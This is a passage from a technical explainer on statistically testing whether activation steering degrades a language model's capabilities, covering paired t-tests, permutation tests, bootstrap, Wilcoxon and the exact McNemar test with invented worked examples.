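# Testing whether steering harms a language model's capabilities: paired t-tests, exact McNemar tests and non-significant results

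## What is compared when steering is tested for harm?

A large language model generates text by passing a prompt through a stack of layers, typically 32 in a small model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Steering changes the model's behaviour at run time by altering these activations, usually by adding a fixed vector at one layer. It doesn't change the weights learned in training. Researchers have used steering to make models refuse more or fewer requests, invent fewer facts and flatter users less.

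Steering can also make a model worse at things it wasn't meant to change, such as arithmetic or general knowledge. Researchers test for this by giving the steered and unsteered models the same questions and comparing their scores. The two scores rarely match exactly, so the main difficulty is deciding whether a small drop reflects damage or chance.

### One steering step

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation in one line:

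h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength, the number that scales v before it is added to h. A common way to compute v uses two sets of prompts, such as safe requests and malicious ones. The vector is the model's average activation at the chosen layer on the safe prompts minus its average on the malicious prompts. Adding v to the activations on a new prompt pushes the model towards safe behaviour.

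Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 2), and v were (0.2, 0.2, −0.1). Steering at strength 2 adds (0.4, 0.4, −0.2), so the layers above receive (2.4, −0.6, 1.8). In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, an activation has 4,096 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

A strength of 2 means little by itself, because activations are larger in some layers and models than in others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. In the toy case, the added vector has length 0.6 and the activation has length 3, so the fraction is 20%.

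Steering shifts the activation that later layers receive whether the prompt is a malicious request or a question about tax law, so it can affect more than the target behaviour. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that training leaves activations concentrated in a limited region, and that later layers can reliably process only activations in or near it. On this account, a large push moves the activation out of the region and makes the output worse. In their experiments, a measure of coherent, on-task output was highest near zero steering strength and declined as the strength grew in either direction. They assume the region exists and do not locate it, but the curves they derive from this assumption fit their measurements closely.

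Steering can also cause damage by shifting concepts other than the one targeted. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, point to evidence that concepts inside a model are not independent. If so, harm depends on the particular vector and task as well as the strength of the steering, and finding no harm on one benchmark is weak evidence that there is none on another. Raj did find that mathematics scores fell on average at settings chosen to protect three other benchmarks.

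Strong steering may do so much harm that no statistical test is needed to detect it. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 64% to 46% under Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Anyone who intends to use a steered model will look for gentler settings, where the drops are smaller and harder to interpret. Raj, for example, searched for the largest behavioural effect that could be achieved while losing no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of accuracy. On a few hundred questions, chance alone can easily produce a gap of one or two points.

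The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. The abstract of *Mind the Performance Gap* gives the same drop as 66% to 46%, because its baseline is the model prompted to show the desired behaviour. That is a fair comparison for someone choosing between prompting and steering. Isolating the effect of steering requires a baseline of the same model on the same prompts at strength zero, which scored 64%.

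### Right answers and judge scores

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluators, distinguishes multiple-choice evaluations from open-ended ones, which have many possible correct responses. The two formats produce different kinds of data and need different statistical tests.

Each answer to a multiple-choice question is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and accuracy is the average score. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice benchmark common in steering papers, covers 57 subjects from abstract algebra to law. Sprejer and colleagues had the model reason in writing before it answered, and they counted a response as wrong if it lacked a valid marker for its final answer. Their accuracy figures therefore mix lost knowledge with lost control over format, though a user would mind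 both.

For open-ended prompts, the comparison uses judge scores, which are quality ratings that another language model gives to each response. Yang and colleagues use a scale of 0 to 2 for fluency and again for whether the response addresses the instruction, while Sprejer and colleagues rate coherence up to 5. Judges also rate whether the steering worked, and a drop in that kind of score is not necessarily harm. Raj's judge, for example, rated sycophancy, refusal and hallucination from 0 to 4, and an experimenter may want those scores to fall.

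A judge's scores can be wrong. Raj hid the steering condition from the judge so that it could not mark responses down just for being labelled "steered". NAAIMES also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which Raj acknowledges not doing. However good the judge is, both conditions need the same judge and scoring instructions, because a difference in scoring could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model.

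The rest of the discussion uses two invented datasets, one of each kind. Example A has 500 multiple-choice questions. The unsteered model gets 400 right and the steered model 388.

| Example A (invented) | Steered: right | Steered: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered: right | 368 | 32 | 400 |
| Unsteered: wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 388 | 112 | 500 |

A flip, called a discordant pair in statistics, is a question that the model answers correctly in one condition and wrongly in the other. Of the 500 questions, 32 went from right to wrong under steering (b), 20 went from wrong to right (c), and the other 448 were right both times or wrong both times. The flip rate is (b + c)/n, here 52/500 or 10.4%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 77.6%, a drop of (b − c)/n, or 2.4 percentage points.

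Example B (invented) has 200 open-ended prompts, and a judge rates each response from 1 to 10. The score delta is the steered score minus the unsteered score on the same prompt, so a negative delta is a drop. The mean delta is −0.15 and the standard deviation of the deltas, a measure of how far they typically lie from their mean, is 1.2. Single prompts commonly move by a point or so in either direction, and the average shift is small beside that movement. (Yang and colleagues subtract the other way round, so that a positive number is a loss. It is worth checking the sign before comparing papers.)

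### The vocabulary of a test

Either drop could be due to luck in which questions the benchmark contains, even if the model gives the same answer to the same question every time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The true drop is the average drop over the whole pool. The observed drop differs from it because the benchmark contains only 500 of those questions.

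The null hypothesis is the assumption that steering makes no difference to the true average. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If a test for a drop gives a p-value of 0.03 and steering actually makes no difference to the true average, about 3 of every 100 repetitions with fresh questions would still show a drop at least this large.

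A one-sided test counts only drops as extreme, while a two-sided test also counts equally large gains. For the tests used here, a drop's two-sided p-value is about twice its one-sided p-value. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided test to check whether cheaper-to-run versions of a model have lost accuracy, because the aim is to detect only losses. The same reasoning applies to harm from steering, provided the analyst chooses the one-sided test before seeing the data, since switching to it after noticing a drop cuts the p-value by about half without adding any evidence.

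A false alarm (type I error) is concluding that steering did harm when it did not. The analyst limits the rate of false alarms by declaring harm only when the p-value falls below a threshold. The threshold is conventionally 5%, a number in which Kübler and colleagues see no deeper meaning. A missed effect (type II error) is failing to detect real harm. With the data fixed, a stricter threshold makes false alarms less likely but missed effects more likely.

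The standard error is the typical distance between the observed average and the true average over repeated draws of questions. It shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed average to 1.96 above it. If the draw of questions were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true average.

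### Why the comparison goes question by question

Someone who saw only the totals of Example A would treat them as two separate measurements. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.79 points for the unsteered run and 1.86 for the steered run. If the runs were independent, their variances (the squared standard errors) would add, so the standard error of the drop would be √(1.79² + 1.86²) = 2.58 points. The 95% interval around the observed drop would run from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of 2.7.

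The runs are not independent, because they use the same questions. A question that is hard for the model without steering will usually be hard for it with steering. The general rule for the variance of a difference has a term for this:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For right and wrong answers it is the share of questions that were right both times minus the product of the two accuracies. In Example A that is 0.736 − 0.80 × 0.776 = 0.1152. The variances of a single answer are 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.1600 unsteered and 0.776 × 0.224 = 0.1738 steered. The variance of the difference on a single question is then

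0.1600 + 0.1738 − 2 × 0.1152 = 0.1034

and the standard error of the drop is √(0.1034/500) = 0.0144, or 1.44 points. The interval now runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 0.4. It still includes zero, but it rules out most of the gains that the wider interval allowed, along with the largest losses. To get the same precision from independent runs, one would need about 1,600 questions in each.

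The improvement arises because the answers to only 52 of the 500 questions flip. The calculation from totals treats the two runs as independent, and independent runs with these accuracies would disagree on about 167 questions.

The standard error of the difference can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone. With the totals still at 400 and 388, it would be 0.68 points if steering lost 12 answers and gained none. If steering lost 112 and gained 100, it would be 2.91 points, which is larger than for independent runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that pairing is a property of the experiment, which has to preserve the item-by-item differences from the start, before a test is chosen. The data in Example B are already paired, since 1.2 is the standard deviation of the deltas, which could not have been calculated from two mean scores and their separate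 spreads.

Using the larger standard error, which ignores the pairing, biases a test for harm in favour of the intervention, because overestimating the noise makes real damage harder to detect. In most other settings, it only makes analysts more cautious about claiming an effect. Kübler and colleagues work through a typical case for models altered to run more efficiently, with accuracy near 50% and a flip rate near 10%, and find that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. In Example A the factor is 1.8.

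Kübler and colleagues trace their method to Quinn McNemar, who pointed out in 1947 that two proportions from the same sample need a different variance formula from two independent ones. For language models, much of the current advice goes back to Miller, a researcher at Anthropic. Miller objected that developers published benchmark results as if the highest score was enough to identify the best model, often without error bars. Miller's paper shows that the paired standard error is smaller than the unpaired one whenever two models agree to some extent on which questions are hard. Models usually do, so Miller calls the reduction "free" because it requires no extra questions or computing.

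In Miller's illustration, two different models have equally spread scores with a correlation of 0.5 (correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1). By the rule above, pairing then cuts the variance by half; the paper gives a third, which is an arithmetic slip. A steered model and its unsteered version share all their weights, so their scores are probably more strongly correlated, at least at modest steering strengths. In Example A the correlation is 0.69 and pairing cuts the variance by more than two thirds. However, pairing removes only the noise that the runs share. If the model picks its words partly at random, that randomness is separate in each run and stays in the difference.

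Miller also recommends publishing the difference, its paired standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is useful to outsiders, who can combine it with the separate standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

With 1.79, 1.86 and 0.69 this returns the 1.44 points of Example A, without access to a single answer.

Later work has mostly built on this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) combines pairing with averaging over repeated answers, which reduces the randomness that remains after pairing. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the standard error is about 4 points with pairing alone and between 1 and 2 points with both. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's estimators from two models to any number.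 The Python library *evalci* (2026) runs paired comparisons by question, and all its routines are decades old, according to its documentation. Steering studies can easily meet the basic requirement of asking the same questions in every condition. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) selects 2,000 MMLU questions once, with a fixed random seed, and uses them for every steering condition.

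Using the same questions in both conditions is not quite enough, because each question's outcomes must also be linked across conditions. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran into this problem in *The Deterministic Horizon*, which studies reasoning rather than steering but makes the same form of comparison. They wanted to show that encouraging language models to reason at greater length makes no material difference on puzzles that require tracking a changing arrangement of elements. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.2 points across twelve models. They kept the outcomes of all 5,000 puzzles for each model and condition but did not link them across conditions, so they could not tell which puzzles a model had solved in one condition and failed in the other.

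Guo and colleagues did not save a puzzle number with each outcome, so they could not run McNemar's test or any other paired test on the puzzles. They instead compared the averages of three repeated runs per condition, which reduced 5,000 puzzles to three data points. These were not independent samples, because the model settings introduced no randomness and the runs differed only through small irregularities in the servers and graphics chips. For GPT-4o the gain was 0.8 points with a p-value of 0.38, which is hard to interpret in either direction with three observations. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and call their claim of no material difference "suggestive" until someone runs a paired test. They also note that such a test would have needed no additional model calls.

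## When does a paired t-test on score deltas work?

In Example B (invented), steering lowered judge scores by 0.15 points on average over 200 prompts. The standard way to check whether chance could explain such a drop is a paired t-test, which divides the mean delta by its standard error:

t = mean delta / (s / √n)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the deltas and n is the number of prompts. In Example B the standard error is 1.2/√200 = 0.0849, so t = −0.15/0.0849 = −1.77, which means the observed mean is 1.77 standard errors below zero.

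If steering made no difference to the true average, t would follow Student's t-distribution with n − 1 = 199 degrees of freedom. This bell curve has slightly heavier tails than the normal curve because s is estimated from the data. For t = −1.77, the two-sided p-value is about 0.08. The 95% interval extends 1.97 standard errors to each side of the mean, from −0.32 to +0.02. With only 10 prompts, it would extend 2.26 standard errors to each side.

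### Fixing the direction beforehand

In Example B, the one-sided p-value for a drop is about 0.04, so the result is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided test. Choosing the direction after seeing the scores raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

Some steering studies use one-sided tests. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses paired t-tests for a mean delta below zero, while *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests for a gain in accuracy. A one-sided test can't count a result in the opposite direction as significant, however large it is.

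A significant result from a two-sided test can also have the wrong sign. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, simulated comparisons between search systems. These have the same structure as a steering test, with two systems scored on the same queries. With 50 queries and a true difference of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the t-test found a significant difference in 9.5% of comparisons. About 7% of those results favoured the worse system.

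### What the t-test assumes

The first assumption is that the deltas are independent, so that knowing the delta on one prompt tells you nothing about how far the delta on another will lie from the average. Twenty rewordings of one question don't amount to twenty observations, but the formula would shrink the standard error as if they did. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* handles this sensibly. Its data cover 14 sets of names for the elements of a puzzle, with about 100 puzzles under each, and the test uses n = 14 rather than 1,400. (Related questions and repeated answers to the same prompt need further treatment.)

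The t-test also assumes that the mean delta would be roughly normally distributed over repeated draws of prompts. Neither the raw scores nor the individual deltas have to be normal. With many independent prompts, the mean delta is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, almost regardless of how the deltas are distributed.

Collecting more prompts brings the distribution of the mean delta closer to normal, but it doesn't change the shape of the distribution of individual deltas. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), an evaluation framework, is slightly wrong to say that the differences themselves must be approximately normal and that large samples ensure this. The error matters because the framework uses a normality check on the data to help choose a test. Whole-number judge scores will usually fail such a check once there are a few hundred of them, which could lead an analyst to avoid a t-test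 that would have worked well.

How many prompts are enough depends on the shape of the deltas:

- **Coarse scales.** On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, a delta can take only five values. This does little harm to the t-test by itself. One of the measures that Urbano and colleagues simulated was the share of relevant documents among the first ten results, which has eleven possible values. The t-test's false alarm rate stayed close to 5% even with 25 queries, probably because the differences were close to symmetric. The more serious cost of a coarse scale is that small declines disappear when both responses get a 2. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) softens a scale of 1 to 4 by using the judge's probabilities for each score. A judge that gives 70% to a 3 and 30% to a 4 then returns 3.3.

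- **Many zero deltas.** Zeros are legitimate data, but they contribute little to making the mean normal. If only six of 200 scores change, the approximation behaves more as it would with six prompts than with 200.

- **Ceilings.** If the unsteered model already gets the top score on most prompts, steering can lower those scores but can't raise them. The deltas then pile up at zero with a tail of losses. Selecting prompts because the unsteered model did well on them in an earlier run creates a different problem if that run also serves as the baseline. Some of the high scores were luck, so a fresh run would tend to score lower even without steering.

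- **Skew.** Suppose that steering occasionally causes a very large drop. A sample that happens to contain few of these drops will have too small a mean loss and also too small a standard deviation. The resulting interval is too optimistic and too narrow at once.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly normal approximations based on the central limit theorem (CLT) perform with few questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of right and wrong answers, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, and counted how often an interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for one model's accuracy contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On small benchmarks, intervals for the paired difference between two models also contained the true difference too rarely. If a model gets every question right, its scores have a standard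 deviation of zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior over each model's accuracy, which came much closer to their stated coverage in small samples. In their title, they warn against the approximation below "a few hundred" datapoints, but they reject any fixed cutoff. Their simulations used only right and wrong answers and the normal multiplier of 1.96. Urbano and colleagues found the t-test reliable with as few as 25 queries on several graded measures, some clearly asymmetric. For judge scores on a scale of 1 to 10, 50 prompts may therefore be plenty if most deltas are non-zero and neither tail dominates, but 200 may be too few if a handful of prompts accounts for the entire drop.

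A paired t-test doesn't check whether the judge's scores are correct. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two AI research assistants on 65 questions, and the difference had a p-value of 0.003 with one judge and 0.219 with another.

### Six collapsed responses

In a variant of Example B, also invented, steering leaves the scores of 194 responses unchanged, but the other six collapse into repetition and lose 5 points each. The mean delta is −30/200, which is again −0.15.

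The standard deviation is now 0.855 and the standard error 0.060, so t = −2.48 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.014. The evidence of harm appears stronger than in the original example because the 194 zeros reduce the spread. But the t-test treats the mean as if it could vary smoothly, even though the entire drop comes from six responses.

A paired permutation test avoids this approximation. It works as follows:

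1. Compute the delta on every prompt and the mean of the deltas.
2. Suppose that steering makes no difference. The two scores on a prompt could then just as easily have had each other's labels, and swapping the labels reverses the sign of the delta.
3. Reverse the sign of each delta or leave it alone, with equal probability, and compute the new mean.
4. Repeat this for every possible pattern of signs, or for a large random sample of patterns.
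5. The two-sided p-value is the share of patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For a one-sided test for harm, count only the means at least as low as the observed one.

Reversing the sign of a zero changes nothing, so only the signs of the six collapses affect the mean. Those signs have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, which produce just seven different means.

| Deltas of −5 | Deltas of +5 | Mean delta | Number of patterns |
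|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −0.15 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.10 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.05 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.05 | 15 |
| 1 | 5 | +0.10 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | +0.15 | 1 |

Two of the 64 patterns have a mean at least 0.15 from zero, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, more than twice the t-test's 0.014. The t-test approximates the distribution over these seven values with a smooth curve, and the tails of that curve contain less probability than the two extreme values actually have.

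With five collapses instead of six, the t-test would give a p-value of about 0.025 and the permutation test would give 2/32, or 0.0625, so only the t-test result would be significant at the 0.05 level. The permutation result is more trustworthy because it comes from counting the possibilities directly.

Neither p-value measures how severe the collapses were. If the six responses had lost 1 point each rather than 5, the mean and the standard deviation would both be a fifth as large, and both tests would give the same p-values.

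The mean also describes this harm poorly. In the original Example B, many scores rose or fell, and −0.15 is the slight downward shift overall. In the variant, 194 of the 200 responses kept their scores and six lost half the scale, so none lost close to 0.15 points. Someone deciding whether to deploy the steered model would learn more from those counts than from the mean.

It also helps to calculate a confidence interval for the collapse rate. For six collapses in 200 prompts, the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single proportion, runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. If each collapse lowers the score by 5 points, this gives an interval of 0.07 to 0.32 points for the true mean drop. The t-based interval runs from 0.03 to 0.27, so it understates how large the harm could be. In repeated samples of 200 prompts with a true collapse rate of 3%, t-based intervals would contain the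 true mean about 93% of the time, and nearly nine in ten of the misses would underestimate the harm.

Steering sometimes causes failures of this kind. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a 32-billion-parameter model to write stories with more changes in social relationships. At the highest strength, an annotating model flagged 8 of 100 stories for disruptive repetition and 5 for degeneration, and found no narrative events in 7 (the groups may overlap). Jung and colleagues kept these stories in their main analysis and reported the failure counts separately. Dropping them would have removed some of the harm from the data.

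### Running the permutation test on larger samples

200 non-zero deltas have 2²⁰⁰ possible sign patterns, too many to list, so software samples them at random. Kübler and colleagues compute the p-value as (k + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of sampled patterns and k is the number of those that give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Adding 1 to both counts includes the observed pattern and prevents a p-value of zero.

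Drawing the patterns at random adds some noise to the p-value. With 10,000 patterns, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002, which matters only for results very close to the threshold. Urbano and colleagues calculate that reducing this error to 0.0005 takes 190,000 patterns. This is still practical because the calculation only reverses signs and averages numbers, and it needs no further responses from the model.

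For the original Example B, a permutation test would also give a p-value of about 0.08, as long as no small group of deltas dominates the total. Urbano and colleagues found the two tests almost identical in practice. They recommend the t-test for means because it is simpler, and the permutation test for other statistics. When few deltas are non-zero, the permutation test is better for means too.

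The paired permutation test's null hypothesis is somewhat stricter than "the true mean delta is zero". *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022) states it as the scores being independent of the system labels, which implies that the deltas are symmetric around zero. If steering slightly improved many responses and made a few much worse, the true mean could be zero even though the null hypothesis was false. This rarely affects a test based on the mean when there are many non-zero deltas, but it can when there are few.

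### The bootstrap and the Wilcoxon test

Evaluation software often includes two other methods alongside the t-test. They are used for different questions, so choosing whichever gives the lowest p-value can be misleading.

| Method | What it assesses | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Whether the true mean delta is zero | Many non-zero deltas, without extreme skew |
| Paired permutation test | Whether the steered and unsteered labels are interchangeable | Few non-zero deltas, or a statistic other than the mean |
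| Bootstrap | How much a statistic would vary between samples of prompts | Large samples and statistics with no simple standard error |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Whether the deltas are symmetric around zero | Roughly symmetric deltas with outliers, or scores that only give an order |

The bootstrap draws n deltas with replacement from the n observed, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. It computes their mean, repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the means as an interval. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) notes that a permutation test assesses the role of chance directly, while a bootstrap test does so indirectly by estimating variance.

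A bootstrap can only reuse failures that are already in the sample. In the collapse variant, its 95% interval for the mean drop is about 0.05 to 0.275, which again excludes the worst plausible harm. Urbano and colleagues found that one common bootstrap test had a false alarm rate of 5.9% at 50 queries instead of 5%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small benchmarks. The bootstrap is more useful for estimating an interval for a statistic like the median delta when there are many prompts.

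The Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops the zeros, ranks the remaining deltas by absolute size, and compares the sum of the ranks for gains with the sum for drops. A 5-point drop ranks above a 1-point gain, but only its rank affects the result, not how much larger it is. This makes the test resistant to outliers, which may not help when the harm from steering consists of a few large drops.

Suppose, in another invented set of 200 deltas, that steering raises 60 scores by 1 point, lowers 12 by 5 points and leaves 128 unchanged. The mean delta is exactly zero, and the t-test and the permutation test both give a p-value of 1. The Wilcoxon test gives about 0.002 in favour of steering, because the ranks of the 60 small gains add up to 1,830 and those of the 12 large drops to only 798. An analyst who read this as a test of the mean would report that steering improved the model, even though the mean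 did not change and 6% of the responses lost 5 points.

When the deltas are symmetric, the Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more data than the t-test if they are also normal, according to the efficiency figures in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy* (2018). If they aren't normal, it needs at most about 16% more, and in many cases less. The paper also observes that researchers commonly ignore the symmetry assumption.

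Experts disagree about how much that matters. Urbano and colleagues recommend abandoning the Wilcoxon test for means because it raised too many false alarms, especially in larger samples. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023), in *Inference at Scale*, extended the simulations to as many as 20,000 queries or users. The t-test and the permutation test stayed close to the expected error rate, while the Wilcoxon test got worse as samples grew because it detected slight asymmetries unrelated to the mean. They also report that Parapar and colleagues had reached the opposite recommendation by simulating new runs on the same queries instead of new queries for the same systems. Simulating new queries is closer to the steering case, where the question is how the same two models would do on other prompts.

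*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that the t-test and the Wilcoxon test both control false alarms well in small samples. It recommends Wilcoxon for numeric judge scores because that test is slightly more conservative and makes no parametric assumptions. However, the false alarm trials on real data randomly swapped the two systems' scores on each item. Swapping makes the deltas symmetric by construction, so these trials did not test skewed deltas. Harm from steering is often skewed, so the t-test or the permutation test is a safer default.

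### Keeping the full scores

Turning each judge score into a pass or a fail can avoid all of this, but it has a downside, which Kübler and colleagues measured on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with two compressed versions of itself, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by its textual overlap with the closest correct reference answer. The original model averaged 59.2%. They then used three one-sided tests to check whether the compressed versions did worse.

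| Compressed version | Average score | p-value, full scores (permutation) | p-value, pass or fail at 0.5 | p-value, which model scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 55.3% | 0.00001 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| 8-bit weights | 58.2% | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 0.0018 |

For the 4-bit version, converting the scores to pass or fail raised the p-value from 0.00001 to 0.042. The first value is the smallest that 100,000 random sign patterns can produce, so the real gap between the two p-values may be larger. The cutoff hides a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 but counts a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as a change from pass to fail. Recording only which model scored higher kept more of the evidence for a difference than the cutoff did, and for the 8-bit version it lost almost none.

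All six p-values are below 5%, so the choice of method would not have changed the conclusion here. In one simulation, Kübler and colleagues included a small loss of quality, and the choice of method did change the conclusion. Testing the full scores gave a p-value of 0.007, while testing only which model scored higher gave 0.073.

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, every non-zero delta is +1 or −1, so the exact McNemar test loses no information about the size of the deltas. Randomly reversing their signs, as the permutation test does, is equivalent to tossing a coin for each answer that changed. The exact McNemar test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. On simulated right-or-wrong data, Kübler and colleagues got a p-value of 0.219 from the permutation test and 0.220 from the exact McNemar test.

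## How does the exact McNemar test work on right and wrong answers?

In Example A (invented), steering made 32 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, so accuracy on the 500 questions fell by 2.4 percentage points. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of an imbalance at least as large as 32 to 20 if steering has no net effect. It uses only those two counts and ignores the 448 questions that were right both times or wrong both times.

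### The two-by-two table

In the two-by-two table for Example A, a = 368 questions were right both times, b = 32 were lost, c = 20 were gained and d = 80 were wrong both times.

Accuracy is (a + b)/n without steering and (a + c)/n with it, so the drop is (b − c)/n. Questions the model gets right both times or wrong both times don't affect which accuracy is higher.

Fay (2020), in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, makes the same point with pairs of twins who take a pass-or-fail test after one twin in each pair is treated. If both twins pass, the pair is no evidence that the treatment helped or hurt. *ARGORA* (2026), which describes a system that improves a language model's answers through structured argument, notes that unchanged answers give information about how hard the questions are, but not about the direction of an effect.

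The unchanged questions do affect the size of the drop, because they count towards n. If the same 32 losses and 20 gains came from 5,000 questions, the drop would be 0.24 points instead of 2.4, but the p-value would be the same.

Kübler and colleagues conclude that running questions that are unlikely to flip wastes computing time in this kind of test. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 questions included 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that one form of compression produced. Dropping questions this way is riskier for steering, because a vector that damages arithmetic, say, could make the model fail questions it had always got right, and the trimmed benchmark would no longer contain them. The drop in accuracy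 is also larger on a trimmed benchmark than on the full one, so it shouldn't be reported as the model's loss of accuracy.

### Flips as coin tosses

The null hypothesis is that steering leaves the model's accuracy over the whole pool of possible questions unchanged. The share of questions that steering would turn from right to wrong (losses) must then equal the share it would turn from wrong to right (gains), so a randomly drawn question that flips is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. This holds even if steering could reliably lose some questions and gain others, as long as the two groups are equally common in the pool.

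If the questions are independent, the number of losses among the flips behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin:

b ~ Binomial(b + c, 1/2)

The probability of exactly k losses is the number of ways to choose k of the b + c flips, divided by 2^(b + c). The one-sided p-value for harm is the probability of b or more losses. The two-sided p-value is twice the smaller tail probability, capped at 1.

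Example A has 52 flips, so we would expect 26 losses if steering had no net effect. The chance of exactly 32 losses is 2.8%. Adding 1.7% for 33, 0.9% for 34 and 0.9% for 35 or more gives a one-sided p-value of 0.063 and a two-sided p-value of 0.126, both above 0.05.

Any statistics package can do this with its binomial test, given 32 successes in 52 trials and a probability of 0.5. Packages define two-sided exact tests in several ways that often give different p-values, but Fay proves that they all agree here because the distribution is symmetric. It's worth checking which count a package or paper labels b. In Fay's table of twins, b counts the pairs in which only the treated twin passed, which corresponds to a gain. Someone who swapped the two counts from Example A in a one-sided test would get a p-value of 0.965 and see no sign of harm.

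The same distribution gives a confidence interval. Of the 52 flips, 61.5% were losses, and the exact 95% interval for the true share is 47% to 75%. This interval includes 50%, as it must when the two-sided p-value is above 0.05. At a flip rate of 10.4%, its limits correspond to a gain of 0.6 points and a loss of 5.1 points. The interval from the paired standard error is similar, from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 5.2 points.

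### How few flips are enough?

If only five answers flip, a two-sided test can't be significant at the 5% level. Even if all five are losses, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Six losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.031. A one-sided test for harm gives the same p-value with five losses and no gains.

When so few answers change, a single gain raises the p-value considerably. Six losses and one gain give a two-sided p-value of 0.125, and with one gain it takes eight losses to bring the p-value below 0.05 again.

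| Flips | Fewest losses for a two-sided p-value below 0.05 | False alarm rate at that cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not possible | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 15 | 4.1% |
| 52 | 34 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 61 | 3.5% |

The false alarm rates, which include equally lopsided gains, are all below 5% because the number of losses has to be a whole number. With 52 flips, for example, a cutoff of 34 losses gives a rate of 3.6% and a cutoff of 33 gives 7.0%, so no cutoff gives exactly 5%.

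Small numbers of flips are common. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tests whether rewording a request changes how well AI agents answer questions about emails. Across 114 comparisons, the median number of flips was 18, and 20 comparisons had fewer than 10. With 18 flips, at least 14 have to be losses for the two-sided p-value to fall below 0.05.

The paper uses the exact test for these comparisons because a bootstrap over all the questions would find an effect too easily. For example, with five losses and no gains on 500 questions, a resampled dataset has a mean drop of zero only if it leaves out all five losses, which has a probability of about 0.7%. Doubling that gives a bootstrap p-value of 0.013, whereas the exact test gives 0.0625.

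### The chi-square, mid-p and t-test versions

The original test was an approximation. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave a formula for judging the difference and its chi-square equivalent:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If steering has no net effect and there are enough flips, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Taking the square root gives z = (b − c)/√(b + c), which can be compared with the normal curve. In Example A, z is 12/√52, or 1.66, and the two-sided p-value is 0.096.

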